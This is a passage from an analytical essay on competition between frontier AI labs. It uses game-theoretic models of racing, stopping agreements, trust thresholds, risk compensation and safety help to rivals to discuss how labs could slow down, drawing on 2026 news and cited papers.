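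The argument that does require a lab to stay in first place is that somebody worse would otherwise control the most powerful system. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, attributed this view to his former colleagues when he resigned in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly, so they feel obliged to build the technology themselves despite the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that the company was trying its best. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and agreed that Anthropic had no plan for solving alignment for superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low.

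Hubinger's estimate makes it harder to justify speed with this argument. If the leader's own system is quite dangerous and a rival's would be worse, the leader has a reason to keep just enough of a lead to avoid being overtaken. Moving faster than that brings the leader's dangerous system sooner without doing more to keep the rival behind.

### What staying in front does to the others

A leader that speeds up to stay ahead also gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Thezvi grants that Anthropic's example spreads good practices but says it also leads other companies to race towards superintelligence. Thezvi considers this a bad trade because even the best current practices are, in Thezvi's view, far from adequate. Someone who thought those practices were nearly good enough could reasonably disagree. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, volunteers tended to take more risk after their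 rival had done so, which is some evidence that rivals respond to speed with speed.

The effect on safety promises may be just as important. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The Center for AI Safety's March 2026 newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, warns of a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, when one lab loosens its commitments, the other lowers its estimate of the chance that the first will pace. In the worked case, with a lead of 0.2, a fall in that estimate from 50 to 45 per cent is enough to make the leader race.

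One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's summary, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. If B took the remark literally, it would conclude that A will never let it catch up. B would then expect no reward for pacing, and the two labs could not reach the good equilibrium.

### Who gets to be the careful lab

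The rule that the careful lab should stay in front gives no useful guidance if every lab thinks it is the careful one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, raised this objection in an open letter to researchers at the leading labs on 8 October 2026 (Bengio, 2026). He writes that each American company believes it must be first and claims that only it will deploy the technology morally. He rejects these claims and argues that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

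An outside judge could in principle settle which lab is right. The closest to this is a semiannual ranking of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, and led in five of the index's six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. This supports Anthropic's view that it is more careful than its rivals. But its grade was only C+, and no company received an A in any area. The index relies on public data and what companies disclose, so it measures policies and practices and provides little evidence of how likely a given system is to cause a disaster.

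The companies' positions can also change quickly. Between the previous edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and Musk's company, then called xAI, fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. A lab that races because it is the careful one today cannot be sure it still will be when it builds the system that matters. Most of the companies with failing grades are also unlikely to overtake Anthropic. Its close rival is OpenAI, so its case for staying in front has to rest on the difference between those two companies.

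Bengio advises individual employees to leave if they truly prioritise safety. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, including much better access to information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. In November he told CBS News that lab researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

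It is hard to say whether following this advice would make a race safer. If the departing staff had mainly been making models more capable, the lab would slow down. If they had been working on safety, the threshold might rise just as fast, provided they continued their research elsewhere and the labs used the results. But the lab would lose the people most likely to object when it took a risk, and its rivals would have more reason to distrust it. Bengio is recruiting as well as warning, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit where safety researchers could continue their work. LawZero tries to build AI that is safe by design and has more than $200 million in new commitments from Canada and Germany.

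The non-profit Center for AI Safety led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against Anthropic released on 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that helps build its more capable successors) while racing to build it first. It also says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

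One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic warns of extinction in public but boasts to prospective investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. The National reported his remarks in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) and noted that the company did not immediately comment. Tegmark also chairs the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. His criticism is consistent with that ranking, because the safest of nine companies can still be unsafe. The statement contains criticism of Anthropic's conduct but no claim that a rival would do better.

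It also doesn't say what Anthropic should do instead, and the signatories would probably disagree about that. They include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who is well known for wanting faster progress. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, runs a competing AI company.

Amodei's defence is Anthropic's record. Besides the delay to Mythos, he cites its support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and its safeguards against biological weapons, which are so strict that competitors advertise their looser ones to biologists. Some of these choices probably did require large sacrifices. They show that the company will give up revenue and some of its lead, but not that it would let OpenAI catch up.

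In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that under Amodei's plan for pacing, the only step Anthropic committed to take regardless of others was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Slowing down depended on agreements with competitors and governments. Anthropic's six-week training delay partly answers that criticism, since the company did not wait for OpenAI to do the same. However, the delay is also consistent with a leader that will give up part of its lead but never all of it.

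## Judging how much trust an agreement to stop needs

An agreement to stop permanently requires more trust than a six-week delay, which ends by itself, because a lab that keeps its word while its rival doesn't cannot resume. Fudenberg and Koh study this harder case in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). Two labs start level and advance at the same speed, and each chooses a date to stop permanently. Profits work as in their September model, and a disaster again ends profits for both labs, but it can happen only while at least one lab is still advancing. Once both have stopped, their profits are safe.

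### Why a rational rival follows

Suppose lab A stops and lab B sees this at once. B alone now decides whether the danger continues. If B goes on, its profit grows, but it risks losing everything it would ever earn. B therefore stops once the hazard exceeds the rate at which progress raises its profit. For example, if progress raises B's profit by 50 per cent a year and the hazard is 0.6 a year, B stops.

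Once A has stopped for good, B's concern for its own future profits gives it a reason to stop too, without any threat from A. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where pauses are reversible, the threat of a future race can give both labs a reason to pace now, but a lab that has stopped for good can't make that threat. While A is still racing, B's concern for its profits gives it no reason to stop, because stopping wouldn't end the danger and B would only fall behind.

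If each lab can observe the other perfectly and knows it to be rational, either one can end the race by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium then takes the technology past the point where the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster, overtakes the profit growth of two level labs. That point can still be very dangerous. In one of their examples, better technology raises the value of the market by 30 per cent a year, and a lab that edges ahead of a level rival also takes customers from it, which is worth another 50 per cent a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. The labs can continue until it matches the two gains combined, at 0.8, after about three and a half years. By then, the formulas imply a 78 per cent chance that disaster has already happened.

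If the two labs could bind themselves to a common stopping date, they would ignore the customers, because any that one lab gained would be lost by the other. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about a year, and the chance of disaster would be 22 per cent. So without such an agreement, even rational labs that trust each other completely may stop far too late. In the paper's equilibria, labs that stop before the upper limit never stop simultaneously, because either would gain by carrying on alone a little longer.

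### What a slow response costs

In practice, B takes time to learn that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh treat this delay as random, with a known average, and assume that any news of a stop is true. Until B learns of the stop, it keeps racing, the hazard continues, and A's profit shrinks as B pulls ahead.

Their main calibration assumes that labs discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and that the hazard of disaster from racing is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within the first year. A lab's own progress adds 50 per cent a year to its profit, and its rival's progress subtracts 25 per cent. The table gives each outcome in years of the lab's current profit.

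| Outcome for lab A | Value |
|---|---|
| Both labs stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| A stops and B never does | 0.74 |

If both labs are known to be rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that one has stopped takes at least 15 years on average to reach the other. If news travels faster, a lab would rather stop first and wait for its rival to notice than race forever.

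Each lab would still prefer the other to stop first, because the lab that continues gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped and stops too. This creates a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in. But the lead is worth little if news travels fast, while every extra month of racing endangers both labs. In this calibration, if news takes a month to arrive on average, the labs should hold out for only a few weeks.

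### When the rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each lab may be a type that never stops, even when stopping is in its interest. Each lab knows its own type but not its rival's. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is rational. The paper uses the odds of rationality, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.25.

A lab that stops first is making a gamble. If the rival is rational, it will follow when it hears the news. If it is not, the lab has frozen its own profits and is still in danger. Stopping first is worthwhile if the odds are greater than

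(cost of stopping alone) / (gain from being followed).

If B never stops, A gets 0.74 by stopping and 1.18 by racing, so it loses 0.44 by stopping. If B learns instantly that A has stopped and follows, A gets 10 instead of 1.18, a gain of 8.82. A should therefore stop first if it thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that B is rational.

Stopping together on an agreed date is a different gamble, because a rational rival stops at the same moment and A doesn't have to wait for it to hear any news. The temptation is to break the agreement for a while, keep racing until news arrives that the rival has stopped, and only then stop. Against a rational rival, this is worse than stopping on time because it prolongs the danger. Against a rival that never stops, it saves A from stopping alone. Keeping to the date is worthwhile if the odds are at least

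(cost of stopping alone) / (cost of waiting for confirmation).

If news takes two years on average, waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 against a rational rival, which is 4.55 less than the 10 from stopping on time. The threshold is therefore about 0.10. Stopping first would need odds of 0.21, because A would be exposed for two years on average before even a rational rival followed.

When news is slow enough for stopping together to need less trust than stopping first, the two thresholds divide labs into three groups.

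| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Too low to stop together | Every equilibrium has both labs racing until disaster |
| Enough to stop together, but not to stop first | Rational labs may stop on a common date, or may race forever |
| Enough to stop first | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, though rational labs may delay |

In the middle group, neither lab will stop alone, but each will stop if it expects the other to, so setting a public date can get both to stop. Transformer reported that Hassabis expressed support at Davos for a pause if every company and country joined, a position that fits this group.

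In the high-trust group, the chance that two rational labs still race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the stopping-first threshold to the odds each lab gives that the other is rational. When news takes a month, the threshold is 0.055. The chance is then at most about 5 per cent if each lab thinks the other is 20 per cent likely to be rational (odds of 0.25), and at most 0.3 per cent if each puts the probability at one half.

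These limits apply only if both labs are rational. If a lab stops first because it sees a 5 per cent chance of being followed, it expects to be ignored 19 times out of 20, and in this model disaster is then certain. The low threshold means that stopping is the better gamble even though it will probably fail.

### Why 5 per cent is so low, and when it rises

In this calibration, racing is so likely to end in disaster that a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much to a lab as racing, so the lab has little to lose by stopping. A lower hazard makes racing more attractive and raises the confidence a lab needs in order to stop. The next table shows the confidence needed when news is instant. The rates are annual, and only the first row uses the paper's numbers.

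| Hazard | Own progress adds | Rival's progress takes away | Racing forever | Stopping alone | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 1.18 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 25% | 2.22 | 1.05 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.5% | 5.71 | 4.44 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 8.33 | 4.76 | 68% |

The hazard must be higher than the profit growth from a lab's own progress, or a rational rival would not follow. All four rows of the table meet this condition. According to the paper, the discount rate should also exceed the profit growth of two labs advancing together. The last two rows meet this second condition, but the first two, including the paper's own calibration, do not. The values are finite in all four rows, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

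A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10 per cent chance of disaster in the first year, which many people in the field would find more plausible than 63 per cent. At that hazard, A needs 23 per cent confidence in one row and 68 per cent in the other, depending on how profitable it is to continue. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide for real labs. It applies to a race that is almost certain to end everyone's profits within a few years, and a lab that believes it is in such a race should be willing to stop even for a small chance that the agreement will work.

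Stronger competition lowers the confidence needed. If the rival's progress took away 40 per cent a year in the first row instead of 25, the confidence needed would fall from 5 to 4 per cent, because a race that never ends would do more damage than a period of waiting for the rival to follow. Enmity makes labs less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the labs in that model have to finish the race.

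An agreement among several labs requires more trust than one between two. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). If one of them stopped and the danger ended only when the other three followed, it would need as much confidence that all three would stop as it would need in a single rival. If the rivals decide independently, the two-lab thresholds of 5 and 23 per cent would require about 36 and 61 per cent confidence in each rival. If one rival were certain to continue, confidence in the others would make no difference.

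Amodei has described a rival of roughly that kind. In January he said labs can't slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). If he is right about their pace and they would never stop, an agreement among American labs would not end the danger in this model, however much the labs trusted each other. But a rival that races today may still be rational, and may be waiting for the same assurance.

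### How talk and faster news change the answer

Statements like those of September are easy to make, so a lab that never intends to stop could make them too. Suppose a rational lab would make such a statement nine times out of ten, and a lab that never stops would do so six times out of ten. Hearing the statement then multiplies the odds that the lab that made it is rational by 1.5. A lab that was 20 per cent confident that its rival is rational becomes about 27 per cent confident. With instant news, that would move it past the threshold in the 23 per cent row of the table.

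An older model of arms races suggests that talk can sometimes do more. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) considers two players who each decide whether to buy new weapons. Almost all players would rather neither did, but there is a small chance that a player is aggressive and wants them whatever the other does. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain, because fear of aggressive players leads the keener of the other players to arm, which gives the rest more reason to arm too. But if aggressive players are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which non-binding talks beforehand make an arms race very unlikely.

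Faster news about a rival's stop affects the two kinds of agreement differently. A lab that stops first wants its rival to find out quickly. A lab that has agreed to stop on a common date can instead use fast news to wait and check that its rival has stopped, but if both labs wait, neither stops. With a one-month lag, A would lose 0.40 by waiting for confirmation from a rational rival, slightly less than the 0.44 it would lose by stopping alone.

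| Average detection lag | Confidence needed to stop together | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

Two labs with odds of 0.09 have about 8 per cent confidence in each other. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, they can stop together. Once the lag falls to just under seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those two lags they can do neither, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Shortening the lag from three years to one would therefore remove their only chance of an agreement.

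In this calibration, the harm occurs only when a lab's confidence is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, a lab always has at least one workable way to stop, and below it, the lab could never have stopped together anyway. In the table's 23 per cent case, where the hazard is 0.1, the harmful range moves up to between about 31 and 48 per cent. But the lags involved are long. At 40 per cent confidence, for example, neither kind of agreement works if the lag is between about three and nine years. Labs that could learn of a stop within a few months have shorter lags than that, so faster news would help them to stop first.

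It would also change the kind of agreement they should make. Labs that have modest trust in each other and learn quickly what the other has done should agree that one will stop first and the other will follow, because a common date gives each a reason to wait for the other. If they learn this instantly and there is some chance that a rival never stops, rational labs can be sure of ending the race only if they stop one after the other. The model doesn't show which should go first, because its labs are identical.

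This effect is separate from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where learning a rival's capability can make labs cut corners. Information about a lab's own stakes can have a third effect. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model two parties in a standoff that becomes riskier until one gives in or disaster strikes. Each has only an estimate of what it would gain by winning. They prove that if both estimates become more accurate without becoming higher on average, disaster becomes less likely. A party that learns it has little to gain gives in sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first change outweighs the second because the standoff ends as soon as either party gives in.

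Suppose that giving in safely is worth 1, and that each party's estimate of its extra gain from winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Their formula then gives a 16 per cent chance of disaster. If better information spreads the estimates evenly between 0 and 1, the chance falls to 13 per cent. A lab that carefully works out how much it would gain by being first may therefore make a standoff safer, even if it learns nothing about its rival. The result can reverse if only one side improves its estimate and the two were unequal to begin with. Raising the stakes themselves, by contrast, makes disaster more likely.

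### Which kind of distrust the thresholds measure

The probability *p* is the chance that a rival would stop once stopping was in its interest. A rival can be rational in the ordinary sense and still not stop. If its leaders sincerely believe that the hazard is 0.1 a year when it is really 1, they will carry on after A stops, and A should count them among those who never stop. Overconfidence about safety is probably a more common reason to keep going than recklessness, and evidence can correct overconfidence but not recklessness.

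Like the September model, this one assumes that a given capability is equally dangerous whichever lab has it, so it leaves out a lab's fear that its rival's methods are worse. The changes below to the instant-news calculation are not in the paper, but they show how much this fear could matter.

Suppose A thinks that the hazard would rise from 1 to 1.5 if it left B to continue alone. This makes stopping alone worse only if B never stops, and the confidence A needs rises only from 5 to 7 per cent. Even if A thought that B alone would cause a disaster immediately, it would need only 12 per cent. A's fear of leaving B alone matters more when the hazard is 0.1. The confidence A needs would then rise from 23 per cent to 38 per cent if it thought its exit would double the hazard, and to 57 per cent if it thought disaster would be immediate.

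A may instead fear that B's existing system will stay dangerous after both labs have stopped, which reduces the value of a successful agreement. In the calibration with a hazard of 1, a leftover hazard of 0.1 cuts the value of a joint stop from 10 to 5 and raises the required confidence to 10 per cent. If the leftover hazard were 0.75 or more, no amount of trust would make stopping first worthwhile. A would then need B to fix its existing system as well as promise to stop building new ones.

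The model also leaves out deception. In it, news of a stop is conclusive, so a rival cannot claim to have stopped and continue in secret. A lab that suspects its rival of this has to be wary of news of a stop as well as of silence.

### When stopping does not settle the matter

The rival's reason to follow also depends on how much of the danger each lab creates. If each lab creates half of the hazard of 1, A's stop cuts the hazard that B faces to 0.5. B's own progress adds 50 per cent a year to its profit, so B is now indifferent between stopping and continuing. If B created less than half of the hazard, it would have a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh note that a lab may embolden its rival by stopping if this makes the race less dangerous.

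If risk persists after both labs stop, each lab weighs its profit growth against how fast the hazard is rising, because it faces the existing hazard either way. When the hazard is severe but constant, stopping makes the lab no safer. In the earlier market-share example, the loss from continuing would never exceed 0.4, while the gain would be 0.8 for two level labs, so the model would no longer set an upper limit on how far they go. Persistent danger is therefore a reason to stop before the dangerous system exists.

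Real labs can also restart. This makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a lab that finds its rival still racing can rejoin the race. But a lab must also keep trusting a rival that has stopped, since the rival could restart later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between countries to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats in secret needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last for about 19 months. If the countries carry out matching safety research and verify it, this rises to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32.

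## Deciding what help to give a distrusted rival

Unlike a joint pause, trying to make a rival lab safer doesn't require an agreement. A lab can, for instance, tell its rival about a flaw in the rival's models. This can backfire, because a rival that learns to build the same system more safely may decide to build a more dangerous one sooner. The helping lab therefore has to predict how its rival will use the help.

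### What each kind of help lets the rival do

The table lists six kinds of help, roughly in order of how easily a rival could turn them into speed.

| Help | What the rival can do with it | How it could add speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about flaws | Close a particular hole | Hardly at all |
| Security help | Stop thieves from taking its models | By freeing some security staff |
| Safety methods | Make a given model behave better | By making a stronger model seem safe enough to build |
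| Safety staff | Improve its tests and its judgement | By moving them to other work |
| Computing power | Run more safety tests | By training stronger models |
| Capability research | Build a stronger system | Directly |

Warnings are the easiest help to justify. Suppose lab A tells lab B about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. B can do little with it except block it or misuse it. The main danger is that someone uses the jailbreak against A's own models, so A needs to trust B to keep it secret more than it needs to trust B's safety work. Helping B with security also protects A, because anyone who stole B's best model could then compete with the leading labs.

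Safety methods are harder to classify. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

Lending B computing power can speed up its AI development even if B uses the loan as promised. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would allow faster testing and support smaller labs. But if A lends B chips for tests that B was going to run anyway, B can use its own chips for training. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that even subsidies to careful developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.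 A lab that thinks its rival is reckless has even less reason to subsidise it. Lending staff has a similar problem, although the staff would at least see how B works.

If A fears B's aims more than B's lack of ability, A should probably offer only warnings and security help, which mainly protect against outsiders.

### How help can buy only speed

Economists call the tendency to take more risk when protected "risk compensation" or "offsetting behaviour". The best-known example is Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously.

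This small model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. B picks a speed *v* between 0 and 1. It wins with chance *v* and causes a disaster with chance *kv*, where *k* is how dangerous its methods are at full speed. B wants to win without a disaster, so it maximises *v*(1 − *kv*). Its best speed is 1/(2*k*), or 1 if that is smaller.

| Danger of B's methods (*k*) | B's speed | Risk of disaster | Risk if B's speed is limited to 0.5 |
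|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |

If A's help cuts *k* from 1 to 0.5, B doubles its speed and the risk stays at one half. If the help cuts *k* to 0.25, B would like to go faster still, but it is already at its maximum speed, so the risk falls to one quarter.

A is worse off as a result. Suppose A wins whenever B does not, and A's own system is perfectly safe. Before the help, A has a 25 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. When the help lowers *k* to 0.5, that chance falls to zero, although disaster is as likely as before. If B also accepts a speed limit of 0.5, the same help halves the risk of disaster and raises A's chance of a safe win to 37.5 per cent.

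B would accept that bargain if it couldn't get the help without the limit. Its chance of a safe win is 25 per cent without help, 37.5 per cent with help and the limit, and 50 per cent with help alone. So A should offer the help and the limit together, and expect B to want to drop the limit once it has the help.

A more careful rival can respond even worse. Suppose B also values avoiding a disaster, whoever wins, half as much as it values winning. It now maximises (*v* + 0.5)(1 − *kv*). When *k* is 1, B goes slowly and the risk is 25 per cent. Cutting *k* to 0.5 raises the risk to 37.5 per cent, because B now has less reason to hold back. The risk returns to 25 per cent when *k* reaches 0.25.

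*Notes on risk compensation* finds the same pattern for a single lab with no competitors. The lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, given how much safety work others have done. If the lab thinks life without AI is better than a catastrophe, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely until the lab reaches a ceiling on useful capability. For example, if life without AI is worth 1 to the lab and reaching the ceiling adds 3, the essay's formulas give a 39 per cent risk of catastrophe with two units of safety work, 53 per cent with four and 31 per cent with eight.

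The essay doesn't claim that real labs behave this way, and notes that studies usually find that efforts to make things safer do some good. One reader objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so they had little caution to give up. The essay's author mostly agreed, but expected developers to hold back more as systems became more dangerous. Anthropic's delays to Mythos and to its next model's training suggest that this has begun, which weakens the objection.

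The same reader pointed out that a lot of safety research measures danger instead of reducing it. This may be the best kind to share with a distrusted rival, because an overconfident lab can learn from it that its methods are worse than it thought. Exaggerating what a method can do is harmful because it can make a lab overconfident. If A's help cuts *k* from 1 to only 0.75 but B believes *k* is now 0.5, B goes at full speed, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

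### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Trager, Bova and colleagues studied risk compensation between competitors in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises the results. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows how much safety it must give up for more performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can build a safer system at the same performance or a stronger one at the same risk. Competition pushes the company towards the stronger system, which can cancel the whole benefit.

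This stops when companies reach a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Any further safety improvement then reduces risk, unless it also helps researchers raise that level. A large improvement may therefore reduce risk even when a small one would not. In this model, an improvement can increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

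These results suggest that the rival A distrusts most may be the one most worth helping with safety, provided A is worried about that rival's recklessness and not its aims. Safety methods are most likely to help a rival that is already racing as fast as it can, because it can't speed up any further, while a moderately careful rival still has room to.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) gives a stronger warning. It models two countries that know different amounts about a technology. In each round, a country can wait or deploy the strongest version it can build. The leader can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both may learn more over time, and a country that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the enmity between them.

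In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the leader's weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The paper gives the approximate points at which the countries change their behaviour, and its formulas imply the overall risks below.

| Risk each time a country deploys its strongest version | What the countries do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, but deploy the weaker version if the laggard draws level | 4% |
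| 19% | Leader deploys the weaker version and laggard waits, but both deploy the strongest if level | 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy the strongest version at once | 17% |

Making the strongest version safer more than quadruples the overall risk, because the countries stop waiting. Even if the strongest version's risk fell to 5 per cent, the overall risk would be about 5 per cent, slightly above the 4 per cent in the top row. These figures assume the countries always settle on the safest equilibrium available, so they don't depend on bad coordination.

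When enmity is higher, countries hold back only if a deployment is more dangerous, so a given safety improvement is more likely to help. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it greatly reduces the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that countries use it instead of the more powerful one. Both suggestions also apply to labs. A could share better safeguards for the kind of model B already sells before sharing methods that would make B confident enough to build its next model.

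### Whether to help the rival catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a case where giving a rival more capability would reduce the risk of disaster. A country that is behind, hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with what it already has will deploy technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. With enmity at 0.95 and other values in the range the paper plots, its formulas imply a 41 per cent risk of disaster while one country is behind and 7 per cent once they are level.

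The effect reverses if the laggard is less hostile or less capable, because the laggard then waits until it catches up. A lab would have to judge its rival's desperation very accurately before acting on this result, and the rival has an incentive to exaggerate its desperation if doing so brings free research. The paper suggests that reducing enmity may be better, since that never increases the risk in its model.

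Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers another reason to help a rival with capability. It argues that capability progress can make a rushed but reasonable developer willing to give up more for safety. This holds only if extra usefulness brings diminishing returns. For a lab that fears falling behind, the returns may increase instead, because a small gain could decide the race.

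A leader could instead share older technology with a rival that agrees to stop its own research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal between countries. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it passes on one of its older ones. The laggard keeps benefiting from the technology without paying to develop it, and the leader keeps the same lead without having to compete for the final prize. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

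Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. A laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that it had no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a new race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this.

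The bargain may work only when the leader is ahead by the right amount. In one of their examples, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of only one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its research to itself. The leading labs are probably too close for any of them to accept permanent second place.

A could still give safety help in instalments. In the small model above, A could keep supplying new tests and methods for as long as B stayed within the speed limit. The threat to stop would be credible, because helping B without the limit would leave the risk at one half and eliminate A's chance of winning. A cannot attach such a condition to a method it has already published. Withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw, by contrast, would leave the public exposed and give A little bargaining power.

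### The case for sharing under the conditions of 2026

Askell and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing. They argue that joint research would solve safety problems, let each lab see what the others are working on, and give their researchers a reason to talk. Labs can do this while competing on everything else. Openness should increase in small steps, so that no lab gains much by cheating at any one step.

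Their five conditions for cooperation are only partly met among the labs in 2026. The most favourable is a high shared loss if everybody defects, since the heads of several labs openly fear a disaster. But safety help can weaken this condition. In the August 2026 essay's model, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause can last only while the risk is above 10 per cent. If shared methods cut the risk from 15 to 8 per cent, each lab would race even if it were sure the other would pause. Labs that had been pausing would then face an 8 per cent risk instead of none, while labs that had been racing anyway would have their risk nearly halved.

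The labs also seem to see a shared gain from cooperating, since they called for a slower pace in September. Some of that gain might come from putting other companies at a disadvantage. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading labs write the rules for everyone else and protect their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

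Two other conditions are that a lab loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates. The leading labs are so close that neither condition holds for help that takes much time. Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder for this reason. Warnings about flaws meet both conditions, because the sender loses almost nothing and the recipient gets little to exploit.

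The remaining condition is trust. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but gave no details. Outsiders can learn little from that, though the labs' own staff may be learning more about each other. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can build on itself just as trust can, so a lab that starts sharing and then visibly stops could do more harm than one that never started.

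Competition law complicates these decisions. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case, even if unfounded, can deter labs from useful safety work. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption, while Lehane thinks the labs don't need one. InfoCom reports that lawyers warn coordination could count as restricting output. A shared limit on pace is much closer to restricting output than a shared list of jailbreaks is, so labs have the most reason to fear a court case over the limit, even though it would make safety help most effective.

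### What the labs share now

The main formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it has six members, those four plus Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). All the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

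The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. Members can report flaws, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data, and threats, such as who is trying to break into their systems and how. They can also report dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to act on its own or to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of this belongs in the top two rows of the table of help, where sharing does little to speed up a rival. But news of capabilities could reveal how far ahead a lab is, which can make a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

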